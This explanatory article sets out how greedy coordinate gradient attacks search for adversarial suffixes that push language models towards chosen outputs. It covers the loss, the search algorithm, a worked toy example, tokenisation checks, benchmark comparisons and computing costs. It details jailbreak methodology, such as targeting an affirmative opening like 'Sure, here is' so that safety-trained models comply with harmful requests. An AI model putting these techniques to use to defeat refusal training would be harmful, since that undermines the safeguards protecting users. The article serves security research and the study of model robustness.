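# Greedy coordinate gradient attacks on language models: how universal adversarial strings are found and why the search budget matters

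## What is a greedy coordinate gradient attack, and what problem does it solve?

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a search method that finds short strings of text which push a language model towards an output chosen in advance. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The strings mostly look like nonsense, with bits of code, stray punctuation and half-words from several languages. Researchers use them to test safety training, since a string that makes a model answer a request it would normally refuse shows that the refusal can fail. The target output doesn't have to be harmful. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, used a modified version of GCG to find strings that make a model answer in German.

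The simplest demonstration forces a model to output random digits. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, tested how often Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, would reply with a chosen row of random numbers. The probability was normally 0%, because the model's training makes it open with an agreement or a refusal. They then ran GCG, which found 256 tokens of gibberish that made the model produce the row every time. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the objection that digits are harmless and that safety training never covered them, but report that the same method also forces outputs that the training does cover.

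### What the attacker can see and change

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of V entries (32,000 for Llama 2). Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers that are all zero except for a one at the token's position in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by a table of weights gives the token's embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers. The model then does arithmetic on the embeddings to compute the probability that each of the V tokens comes next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

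Software wraps the user's message in a chat template before passing it to a chat model. The template typically contains general instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn and another marker after which the reply begins. The user controls only the message. GCG can change l tokens of that message, called the suffix, which usually come at the end, after the request. The template's closing marker comes between the suffix and the reply, so the attacker never controls the end of the model's input.

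Developers also train chat models to decline harmful requests, and researchers call models trained this way "aligned". But a refusal is still only a likely continuation of the text, and a different input can make it less likely.

How well an attacker can exploit this depends on access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does, and can compute gradients and the exact probability of any reply. A gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which some score would change if that number moved slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. An attacker with black-box access sees only the text the model writes. GCG needs white-box access, but the string it produces is plain text that anyone can paste into any model.

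### The loss

The search needs a score that improves long before the attack succeeds. Counting successes won't do, because almost every suffix scores zero. GCG uses the negative log probability of the target. Write x for everything the model reads before its reply (template, request and suffix) and t₁ to t_H for the H tokens of the target. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

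A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target. Each term scores one target token assuming the model has already written the ones before it, so a single pass over the prompt and target together gives all H terms.

In a small example, the target is three tokens, the digits 7, 4 and 1. With the current suffix, the model gives the 7 a probability of 0.01, the 4 a probability of 0.2 after the 7, and the 1 a probability of 0.5 after both. The whole target therefore has probability 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. In natural logarithms the loss is 4.61 + 1.61 + 0.69 = 6.91, and two thirds of it comes from the first digit, where the model is much more likely to start a sentence. If swapping one suffix token raises the probability of the 7 to 0.1, the loss falls by 2.30, even though the model would still write the target only once in a hundred tries. Raising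 that probability from 0.1 to 1 would lower the loss by the same amount. The logarithm helps the search because a tenfold gain in probability lowers the loss equally for poor suffixes and good ones.

There is a handy threshold at log 2, about 0.69. Below it the whole target has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens must too, and a model that always writes its most probable token will write the target. (The converse doesn't hold, since a token can be the most probable with much less than half.)

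The formula of Zou and colleagues sums the loss over the target's tokens, as do the definitions in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) and *Claudini* (2026). *Claudini* counts more than thirty descendants of GCG and works largely on token forcing, the task of making a model output one exact string. Training software commonly reports the average loss per token instead, and mistaking that average for the sum can make an attack look much closer to success than it is. For a 16-token target, an average loss of 0.1 adds up to 1.6, which gives the full string a probability of only about 0.2.

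### Why text is harder to search than an image

A loss like this one is easy to minimise over an image because pixel brightness can change by tiny amounts. The gradient gives the direction of each change, and many small changes add up. The first successful optimisation attacks on chat models therefore targeted models that accept images, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked four such models this way, with at most 500 steps per attack, and made every model produce toxic text of their choosing in every trial.

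Swapping one token for another replaces its whole embedding at once instead of changing it slightly, so the gradient measured before the swap is a poor guide to the loss after it.

The number of possible strings can't be the main obstacle, although people often say it is. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form 32,000²⁰ strings, about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try, but there are far more possible images. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) puts the number of possible 224 × 224 images at about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷, against 10¹²⁸ for 32 words from a dictionary of ten thousand. The same study minimised one loss on one model in two ways, by optimising an image and by optimising 32 text tokens, which take up as much space inside the model as the image does. The text search used about twelve times the computation and still ended with the higher loss. Its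 loss was higher even than that of images that had to stay within 16/255 of a panda photograph at every pixel.

Zou and colleagues report anecdotally that attacks become fairly trivial when the attacker can adjust the embeddings directly. Akar calls such embeddings soft tokens. They typically match no entry in the vocabulary, and a chat window accepts only text, so they are useless outside the laboratory. But the finding also suggests that many inputs would give the attacker the desired result, and that the hard part is finding one made of real tokens.

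### From HotFlip to GCG

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients on text by treating the entries of the one-hot vector as if they could vary smoothly. This let them estimate the effect of every possible swap with one forward and one backward pass, instead of running the model once per swap. Their main target was a classifier that read news stories letter by letter. Changing one letter of the word "mood" in a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday changed the classifier's label from World news, at 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, at 95%.

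Each HotFlip attack was designed for one text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, averaged the gradient over batches of film reviews to search for three words that would make a classifier label any positive review negative. Putting the words they found in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A string that works across inputs is called a universal string.

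Both methods lean heavily on the gradient's estimate, which can be quite wrong. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, demoted it to a filter. The gradient picks a shortlist of k promising replacements for one position, and the model then runs on each of them to get its exact score. They weren't attacking anything. They wanted prompts that draw facts out of a model, and theirs retrieved 43.3% of the facts in a standard test, against 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. (The text half of the image comparison above used this search.)

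Most parts of the greedy coordinate gradient attack existed when chat models with refusal training arrived, but automatic search rarely worked on these models. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported testing two existing searches, giving each 30 tokens with which to make a model produce one to three toxic tokens. ARCA swaps tokens one position at a time, and they considered it stronger than HotFlip and the trigger method. GBDA replaces the choice of token with adjustable probabilities. Against Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, ARCA succeeded at best 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

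To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were just weak, Carlini and colleagues tested the searches on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They built the test cases by brute force, so each had at least one known solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, the rates were only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because these searches usually fail even when a solution exists, their failure against a model is no evidence that it is safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break text-only models as well.

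GCG appeared the following month, with Carlini and Nasr among its authors. Its search is very similar to AutoPrompt's. The main change is that each step considers replacements at every position of the suffix, while AutoPrompt chooses one position beforehand.

### AdvBench and the affirmative opening

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a set of harmful material they built for the purpose. An uncensored language model wrote the items in batches of ten, each based on five examples the researchers had written. The set has two tasks with 500 items each. In the strings task, the attacker succeeds only if the model outputs one exact text, which is 3 to 44 tokens long with a mean of 16. In the behaviours task, each item is an instruction, and any reasonable attempt by the model to carry it out counts as a success, which sometimes takes a human to judge.

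They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, on the first 100 items of each task, giving both 20 adjustable tokens and the same number of steps and candidates. When the model had to produce an exact string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded 25% and 3% of the time. The gap was smaller on behaviours, where the model only had to comply and each behaviour had its own suffix. GCG succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2, and AutoPrompt 95% and 45%. Because the older search nearly matched GCG on behaviours with Vicuna, some of the 2023 breakthrough probably came from the choice of target rather than the search.

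A behaviour has no single right answer to use as the target, so Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the reply, in which the model agrees and repeats the request. For a request to write a poem about rain, the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". They hope that a model that has started by agreeing will go on to write the rest. They give two reasons for not using a full reply as the target. Many other replies would do equally well, and some of them may be more probable under the model than the scripted one. A scripted reply also fits only one request, while they wanted a suffix that works on many.

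Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give good evidence for why targeting the first words of a reply works. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. So a good part of the apparent safety depends on the first few words. When they instead started the safety-trained models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Training can also affect later tokens. A method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppresses unsafe tokens between positions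 20 and 100 of the reply about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method does.

Targeting only the word "Sure" can backfire in text, although targeting the first token was often enough in attacks through images. A suffix can make "Sure" likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke, so the loss is low even though the model doesn't answer the original request. Repeating the request in the target makes this much less likely, but the suffix then has to force more tokens.

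Even the longer opening is only a proxy for compliance. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, found that newer models often produce the opening and then give an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Success rates based on the opening have the same weakness. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging a reply by its first words substantially overstates success compared with having GPT-4o assess its meaning. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) still optimises for the affirmative opening. The opening remains in use because its probability can be computed in a single pass through the model, while nobody can add up the probabilities of every compliant reply.

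## How does one step of the search work?

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to roughly estimate the effect of every possible single-token swap in the suffix. It then runs the model on a random sample of 512 of the swaps that look best and measures the loss for each. Zou and colleagues motivate GCG with greedy coordinate descent, which measures the loss for every possible swap and keeps the best. With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, that would take about 640,000 runs of the model to change a single token.

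### Algorithm 1

Zou and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1, which takes a starting suffix and repeats this step T times:

1. Run the model on the current suffix and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
2. At each position, put the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries on a shortlist.
3. Make B copies of the suffix. In each copy, choose one position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
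4. Run the model on every copy (a forward pass) to measure its exact loss.
5. Adopt the copy with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

In their main experiments, k was 256, B was 512 and T was 500. The starting suffix is usually a row of exclamation marks, though the algorithm doesn't require this. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) built a variant designed to produce readable strings and found that exclamation marks were a poor starting point for it.

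In the attack's name, "coordinate" means that only one position changes at a time, as *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains. "Greedy" means that the search takes the best swap it has just measured, without considering later steps. If two replacements help only when combined and each makes the loss worse on its own, a greedy search has no direct way to reach the pair.

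### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let $x_i$ be the token now at position i, and let $E_v$ be the embedding of a possible replacement v. The rest of the network receives only the embedding at that position, so the loss is a function of that vector. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to it. For a small move of the vector, the loss changes by approximately the dot product of $g_i$ with the move. Replacing $x_i$ with v moves the vector from $E_{x_i}$ to $E_v$, which gives

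$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(x_i \to v) \approx g_i \cdot (E_v - E_{x_i}) = g_i \cdot E_v - g_i \cdot E_{x_i}$$

The one-hot gradient consists of exactly these dot products. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one row of the table, so by the chain rule the gradient's entry for token v at position i is $G_{i,v} = g_i \cdot E_v$. The estimate becomes

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(x_i \to v) \approx G_{i,v} - G_{i,x_i}$$

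The estimated effect of a swap is the new token's gradient entry minus the old token's. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this difference in HotFlip to find the swap with the largest estimated increase in a classifier's loss. One backward pass gives $g_i$ for all positions, and multiplying these vectors by the embedding table gives all 640,000 entries. Shin and colleagues point out that this multiplication is no larger than the one a language model already uses to turn its final layer's output into token probabilities.

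GCG ranks tokens by $G_{i,v}$ alone and drops the second term. This doesn't affect the ranking at any one position, because the second term depends only on the current token and is the same for every replacement. But the term differs between positions, so the raw entries can't be used to compare a swap at position 3 with a swap at position 8. Descriptions of GCG often overlook this. *TAO-Attack* (2026), for example, describes the raw entry as reflecting how much the loss would change with token v at position i, which is right only up to a constant that varies by position.

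The mistake does not affect GCG, which never compares raw entries across positions, though it would matter in a search that did. GCG draws positions uniformly, so with 512 candidates and 20 positions, each position gets about 26 candidates per step, regardless of how promising its replacements look. It also draws uniformly within each shortlist, so the top token is as likely to be chosen as the 256th. The shortlists together hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and a step has about a 9.5% chance of measuring any particular one, so most steps do not try the swap with the best estimate.

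### A worked example

An invented case shows the whole step. The vocabulary has six tokens, A to F, the suffix has three positions, k is 2 and B is 4. The current suffix is B D F, and the target is a row of three digits. The loss is 3.0, so the model gives the row a probability of about 5%. The backward pass returns these gradient entries:

| Position | Current token | A | B | C | D | E | F | Shortlist |
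|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | C, E |
| 2 | D | −1.1 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 | C, A |
| 3 | F | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | A, D |

The lowest entry in the table is −1.3, for C at position 2. The current token there has an entry of −0.9, so the estimated change from that swap is only −0.4. The entry for C at position 1 is −0.9, but the current token there has an entry of 0.1, so the estimated change is −0.9 − 0.1 = −1.0, the largest estimated decrease of any swap.

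The shortlists allow six swaps. Four random draws produce these candidates, and the model runs once on each:

| Candidate | Change | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C D F | position 1, B to C | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| B D A | position 3, F to A | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| B D D | position 3, F to D | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| B A F | position 2, D to A | 2.8 | 2.5 |

A search that relied on the estimates alone would move to C D F, the swap with the best estimate, but this raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.4. The gradient gives only the slope of the loss at B's embedding. The loss falls at first in the direction of C, then rises again before reaching it. The swap to B A F has the worst estimate of the four but lowers the loss to 2.5, so GCG adopts it, and the probability of the digits rises to about 8%.

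The step also depended partly on luck, because four draws from the six shortlisted swaps gave B A F only about an even chance of being in the batch. The shortlists left out nine possible swaps, some of which might have been even better.

### How good is the estimate?

In real models, the estimate is so poor that cases like this are common. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, attribute this to the linear formula leaving out an error term that depends on the distance between the old and new embeddings, which can be large. According to *TAO-Attack*, the score may also favour long jumps, because a dot product grows with the length of the move as well as its alignment with the downhill direction. A distant token can therefore outrank a nearer, better-aligned one.

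Li and colleagues tested the ranking by optimising a single-token suffix for 100 steps with a shortlist of 64. At every tenth step they compared the gradient's order with the order of the measured losses, for a total of 640 pairs of ranks. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Adding a distance penalty to the score raised it to 0.285, which supports their explanation. The test was small, with ten shortlists from one position, and it covered only tokens already shortlisted by gradient from the whole vocabulary. It is good evidence that the order within a shortlist means little, but it doesn't show whether the shortlist is better than a random set of tokens.

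A larger experiment in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) helps answer that question. It used GCG for a harmless task, finding text that strongly activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to correspond to one concept. The researchers took intermediate strings from earlier runs and generated new single-token swaps for each, some from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens and others from the model's own predictions of likely text. They then checked how the gradient had ranked the swaps that helped.

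Among swaps from the shortlist, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the largest gains clustered near the top. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the entire vocabulary instead, the better-ranked part contained more of the improvements, so the gradient does carry some information about which tokens to try. But it also missed many good swaps. Tokens to which the model assigned a high probability in context often helped despite a very poor gradient rank, and most of the helpful tokens at the very bottom were punctuation and formatting.

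I take these results to be roughly compatible, although the tasks and settings differ.

The gradient is useful for narrowing tens of thousands of tokens to a shortlist of a few hundred, but it ranks the tokens on that shortlist poorly. If their order is mostly noise, sampling uniformly from the shortlist is less wasteful than it looks. However, large gains cluster near the top ranks, which suggests that favoring those ranks somewhat would improve the search.

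Because GCG computes the exact loss of every candidate, a misleading gradient estimate can waste a forward pass but can't give a bad candidate a good score. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the backward pass with a predicted gradient and leaving the rest of GCG unchanged, including the exact loss computation.

The gradient has no influence if the shortlist length, k, equals the vocabulary size. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) faced this problem with a vocabulary of just two tokens, where any k of 2 or more shortlists every token. Its version of GCG sets k to 1 and measures a swap at every position where the top-ranked token differs from the current one. With a normal vocabulary, k is a compromise, because a short list relies heavily on a noisy ranking and a long one uses more of the 512 measurements on tokens that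 the gradient ranks low.

### Why the loss can go up

The last line of Algorithm 1 picks the best of the B candidates without comparing it with the suffix the step started from. Suppose the next step of the toy example starts from B A F, which has a loss of 2.5, and the four new candidates have losses of 2.7, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.6. The algorithm adopts the candidate with a loss of 2.7, so the loss goes up.

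The loss can't rise in a step whose batch includes the current suffix. This can happen because Algorithm 1 allows a position's current token onto that position's shortlist, so a draw can "replace" a token with itself. The algorithm also repeats older suffixes, because it keeps no record of what it has tried. In five test runs with 64 candidates per step, Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the suffixes GCG measured were repeats.

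Thompson and Sklar found that the loss occasionally rose in practice, when a step explored only poor replacements, and prevented this by keeping a buffer of the best strings so far. The variant in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* simply keeps the current string when no candidate improves on it. In AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues instead score the prompt after every step on data held back from the search, and return the best prompt from the whole run. Algorithm 1 as written returns the suffix it has after the last step.

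A search that rejects every increase in loss can get stuck on a string that no single swap improves. Occasionally accepting a worse string gives the search a way out, at the risk of losing a good string.

GCG often gets stuck. Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times on each of 50 features, most of them hard, using the same starting text and varying only the random draws. The runs often reached very different activations. The median gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the highest activation that any text in a large dataset produced. The starting text also mattered, with model-written text beating random tokens in 62% of comparisons. So one failed run from one starting suffix is weak evidence that no good suffix exists.

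### Suffixes that change when written as text

GCG searches over sequences of token numbers, but someone using a chat window or a typical commercial service can send only text. The service uses software called a tokeniser to split the text into tokens, and the result may differ from the sequence that the search found. For example, if the suffix contains the token "sun" followed directly by the token "flower", they form "sunflower" when written as text. If the vocabulary has a single token for that word, the tokeniser will use it. The model then receives a shorter suffix with different embeddings, so the loss that GCG measured doesn't apply to it.

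The usual safeguard is to convert each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discard it if the tokens have changed. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, GCG does this unless every candidate in the batch fails, in which case it keeps them all. Restricting the search to tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters makes failures rarer, as Geiping and colleagues note, but doesn't rule them out. Li and colleagues found that even the usual starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks, didn't tokenise properly for Llama 3.1, so they started from ten repetitions of "Sure!" instead.

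Testing the suffix alone isn't enough either, because its first token can merge with the end of the request and its last token with the start of the template's closing marker. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, checks the entire conversation at once. Across 3,000 GCG runs and 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more token sequences that no text can produce than the older check did. The extra cases turned up in 94% of the runs, and in some cases they made up as much as 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check.

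The stricter check, together with fixes to the handling of spaces and end-of-turn markers, raised attack success by up to 28% on some models. The weights, requests and attack algorithm were unchanged, so faulty tokenisation can make a model look more robust than it is. The 28% figure measures the combined effect of all these fixes.

Thompson and Sklar recommend storing the attack as text throughout, which also helps when several models with different tokenisers share one string. They advise barring special tokens, such as those that mark the beginning or end of a sequence. These can be powerful in an attack on an open model, but a chat service would probably filter them out or treat them as ordinary characters.

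### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three other searches, AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, on AdvBench. Each method had 20 adjustable tokens and 500 steps. These tokens made up the entire user message when the goal was to elicit an exact string, and followed the request when the goal was to elicit a behaviour.

| Model | Method | Exact strings: success | Exact strings: loss | Single behaviours: success |
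|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 4% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 11% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% |

The losses are probably averages per token. If AutoPrompt's loss of 0.9 on Llama 2 were a sum over the whole string, a typical string would have a probability of around 40%, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 3%.

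Instead of swapping tokens, GBDA and PEZ adjust continuous numbers, as an attack on an image would. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA. The method gives every position a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, feeds the model an average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities, and improves the probabilities by gradient descent. At the end it samples real tokens from them. This last step is the weak point, because the loss was minimised for blended embeddings rather than real tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sampled texts fail even when the optimisation has gone well, so they draw several.

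PEZ, introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), stays closer to real text. It keeps a continuous vector for each position. At every step, it computes the gradient using the nearest real token embeddings, then applies that gradient to the continuous vectors. Small changes can build up over many steps until a different token becomes the nearest. PEZ therefore runs the model on real tokens, but it doesn't measure a set of alternatives and choose the best, so it can make a bad move without detecting it.

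Both methods had worked well on the problems they were built for. Guo and colleagues cut the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, on a news classification test from 95.1% to 2.5%. Wen and colleagues found eight-token descriptions of pictures that scored nearly as well as another tool's descriptions of about 77 tokens. Making a chat model write one exact string is much harder, because every token has to be right, while there may be thousands of ways to confuse a classifier.

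In this comparison, however, GCG used much more computation than PEZ and GBDA. Zou and colleagues ran 16 sequences at once for each of those two methods and kept the best, which took 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes over 500 steps. GCG used 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, PEZ and GBDA each used less than a tenth of GCG's total. Both scored zero with that budget, but we don't know how much of the gap would remain if the budgets were equal.

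AutoPrompt is the better comparison because it had the same shortlist length of 256 and the same 512 candidates per step. It differs only in choosing one position to change before each step. In the toy example, choosing position 1 or 3 in advance would have ruled out the swap that cut the loss to 2.5. Zou and colleagues call considering every position a seemingly minor change and were surprised by the size of its effect. They suspect that ARCA, which also works on one position at a time, would gain from the same change.

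Duplicate candidates may explain part of the effect. A shortlist of 256 tokens at one position allows at most 256 different swaps, so if AutoPrompt drew all 512 of its candidates from that list, at least half were duplicates. GCG's 512 draws from 5,120 swaps would contain about 487 different ones. A longer shortlist might therefore have brought AutoPrompt closer to GCG, though the gradient ranked the additional tokens lower. The choice of position mattered most when the target was an exact string. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt's average loss on these targets was low, at 0.5 per token, but it still failed to elicit three quarters of them.

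## What does a run cost, and where does the computation go?

A standard 500-step GCG run against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. More than 99% of them go into measuring candidates, because each of the 512 candidates per step needs its own pass through the model.

### The cost of one step

Researchers count this work in FLOPs, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. *Claudini* follows *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) in using a common approximation:

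$$\text{FLOPs}_{\text{forward}} = 2N(i+o), \qquad \text{FLOPs}_{\text{backward}} = 4N(i+o)$$

Here N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, and i + o is the number of input and output tokens, which for GCG make up the template, the request, the suffix and the target. The forward pass has a factor of 2 because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes twice as much computation because, in training, it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the values passing through the network. GCG never changes the weights and can skip their gradients, so the formula probably overstates its backward pass. The formula also omits the computation that compares tokens with one another, but this adds well under 1% for a 7-billion-parameter model processing 100 tokens.

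For a model of that size and 100 tokens in total, the bill is as follows:

| Item | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 2 × 7 billion × 100 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| 512 candidates | 512 × 1.4 × 10¹² | 7.17 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gradient (one forward and one backward pass) | 6 × 7 billion × 100 | 4.2 × 10¹² |
| One step | candidates plus gradient | 7.21 × 10¹⁴ |
| 500 steps | 500 × 7.21 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |

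Computing the gradient takes as much computation as evaluating three candidates. With 512 candidates per step, that is 3/515 of the step's computation, or about 0.6%, whatever the size of the model or the length of the prompt. Even with only 64 candidates, it would be 4.5%. Computing the gradient more efficiently therefore saves almost nothing, and the only way to greatly reduce a run's computation is to evaluate fewer candidates or use less computation on each one.

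In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues use the same formula to estimate that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. This is less than half the figure in the table, although the model is larger, because they also count the savings from reusing earlier computation. By their figures, generating a 256-token reply takes 3.8 × 10¹² FLOPs, so one step of the search takes as much computation as about 87 replies, and 500 steps take as much as about 43,000.

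Beyer and colleagues prefer FLOPs to clock time because the count doesn't depend on the hardware and depends less on how well someone has tuned the code. *Claudini* likewise compares attack methods at equal FLOPs. Its budgets include 10¹⁷ for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 10¹⁸ for one with 70 billion. At 100 tokens, 10¹⁷ FLOPs would pay for only about 140 standard GCG steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 10¹⁸ would pay for the same number on the 70-billion one. (Some of its prompts were shorter, which stretches the budget.)

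### How much of the search space a run covers

A 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 640,000 single-token swaps at each step. The shortlists keep 5,120 of these (0.8%), and GCG measures 512 (0.08%).

Over 500 steps this adds up to 256,000 measurements, which is only 40% of the swaps available from a single suffix. Greedy coordinate descent, which measures every swap, would use about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on its first step, as much as two and a half complete GCG runs. Adopting one swap changes the losses of all the others, so measurements from different steps can't be combined into a map of the search space. There are also about 195 billion ways to change two tokens at once, none of which standard GCG tries in a single step.

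Newer models tend to have larger vocabularies. *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists 128,256 tokens for Llama 3 and 151,936 for Qwen2.5. A 20-token suffix therefore has 2.6 million possible swaps on Llama 3 and 3.0 million on Qwen2.5. A search with the original settings tests only about 0.02% of them per step. This doesn't necessarily make the search harder, since a larger vocabulary may also contain more useful tokens.

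### More requests, more models and longer suffixes

The cost multiplies when one suffix has to work on many requests. To find such a universal string, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over all the requests and models, so each candidate needs a separate forward pass for every combination of request and model. They used 25 requests, and for the strings they hoped would transfer to other models they optimised on two or four models at once. At 100 tokens per request, the formula gives these costs:

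| Requests | Models | Forward passes per step | FLOPs for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one 7B | 512 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 25 | one 7B | 12,800 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 25 | one 7B, one 13B | 25,600 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 25 | two 7B, two 13B | 51,200 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The figures for 25 requests are upper limits because the algorithm starts with one request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all those so far. If it added them at even intervals, the run would take about half as much computation. Without that saving, finding a universal string for 25 requests takes as much computation as 25 separate runs of the same length. The universal search is worthwhile only if the string also works on new requests, which then need no search.

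An attack can also take more computation when the model is resistant, because the attacker needs a longer suffix and more steps. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained models never to write the word "purple" and then used GCG to make them write it. Against an instruction-tuned Llama model without this training, GCG found a 20-token suffix in 100 steps. After the training, GCG needed about 100 tokens and 500 steps. When they trained the model further on examples of GCG suffixes, GCG needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps.

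If everything except the suffix takes up 80 tokens and the search width stays the same, attacking the trained model takes about 9 times as much computation as attacking the original. After further training, the attack takes about 87 times as much as on the original, so a budget that is ample for one model can be far too small for another of the same size.

### Memory

Memory limits how many candidates a graphics card (GPU) can process at once. The model normally outputs a score for each entry in its vocabulary at every position in the text. For 512 candidates of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 1.6 billion scores, which take up 3.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Llama 3's larger vocabulary raises this to 13 gigabytes. With that vocabulary and 1,000 tokens per candidate, the scores would take up 131 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte card can hold even without the model's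 weights. Only the scores that predict the target affect the loss, so code can be written to avoid computing most of the others.

Geiping and colleagues saw memory use spike at every step when computing the gradient, because the backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer. They reduced the spike with gradient checkpointing, which discards some of these values and recomputes them when needed. The recomputation adds roughly one more forward pass, which is negligible next to evaluating 512 candidates. With this and other changes, they could attack a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on RTX A4000 cards, which they describe as consumer-grade.

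The simplest way to save memory is to process the candidates in smaller groups. A card that can't hold 512 candidates can measure eight groups of 64 and then choose the best of all 512. The search is the same, apart from rounding, though it may take longer because small groups can leave part of the card idle. Reducing B to 64 also solves the memory problem, but it weakens the search because GCG then measures only an eighth as many candidates.

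The number of candidates per step, B, is easy to confuse with the number a computer processes at once, because Zou and colleagues call B the "batch size", a term that often means the latter. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a small software package that implements the attack, has separate settings for them. "Search width" is the number of candidates per step, 512 by default, and "batch size" is the number processed at once. A batch size of 64 reported in a paper could refer to either.

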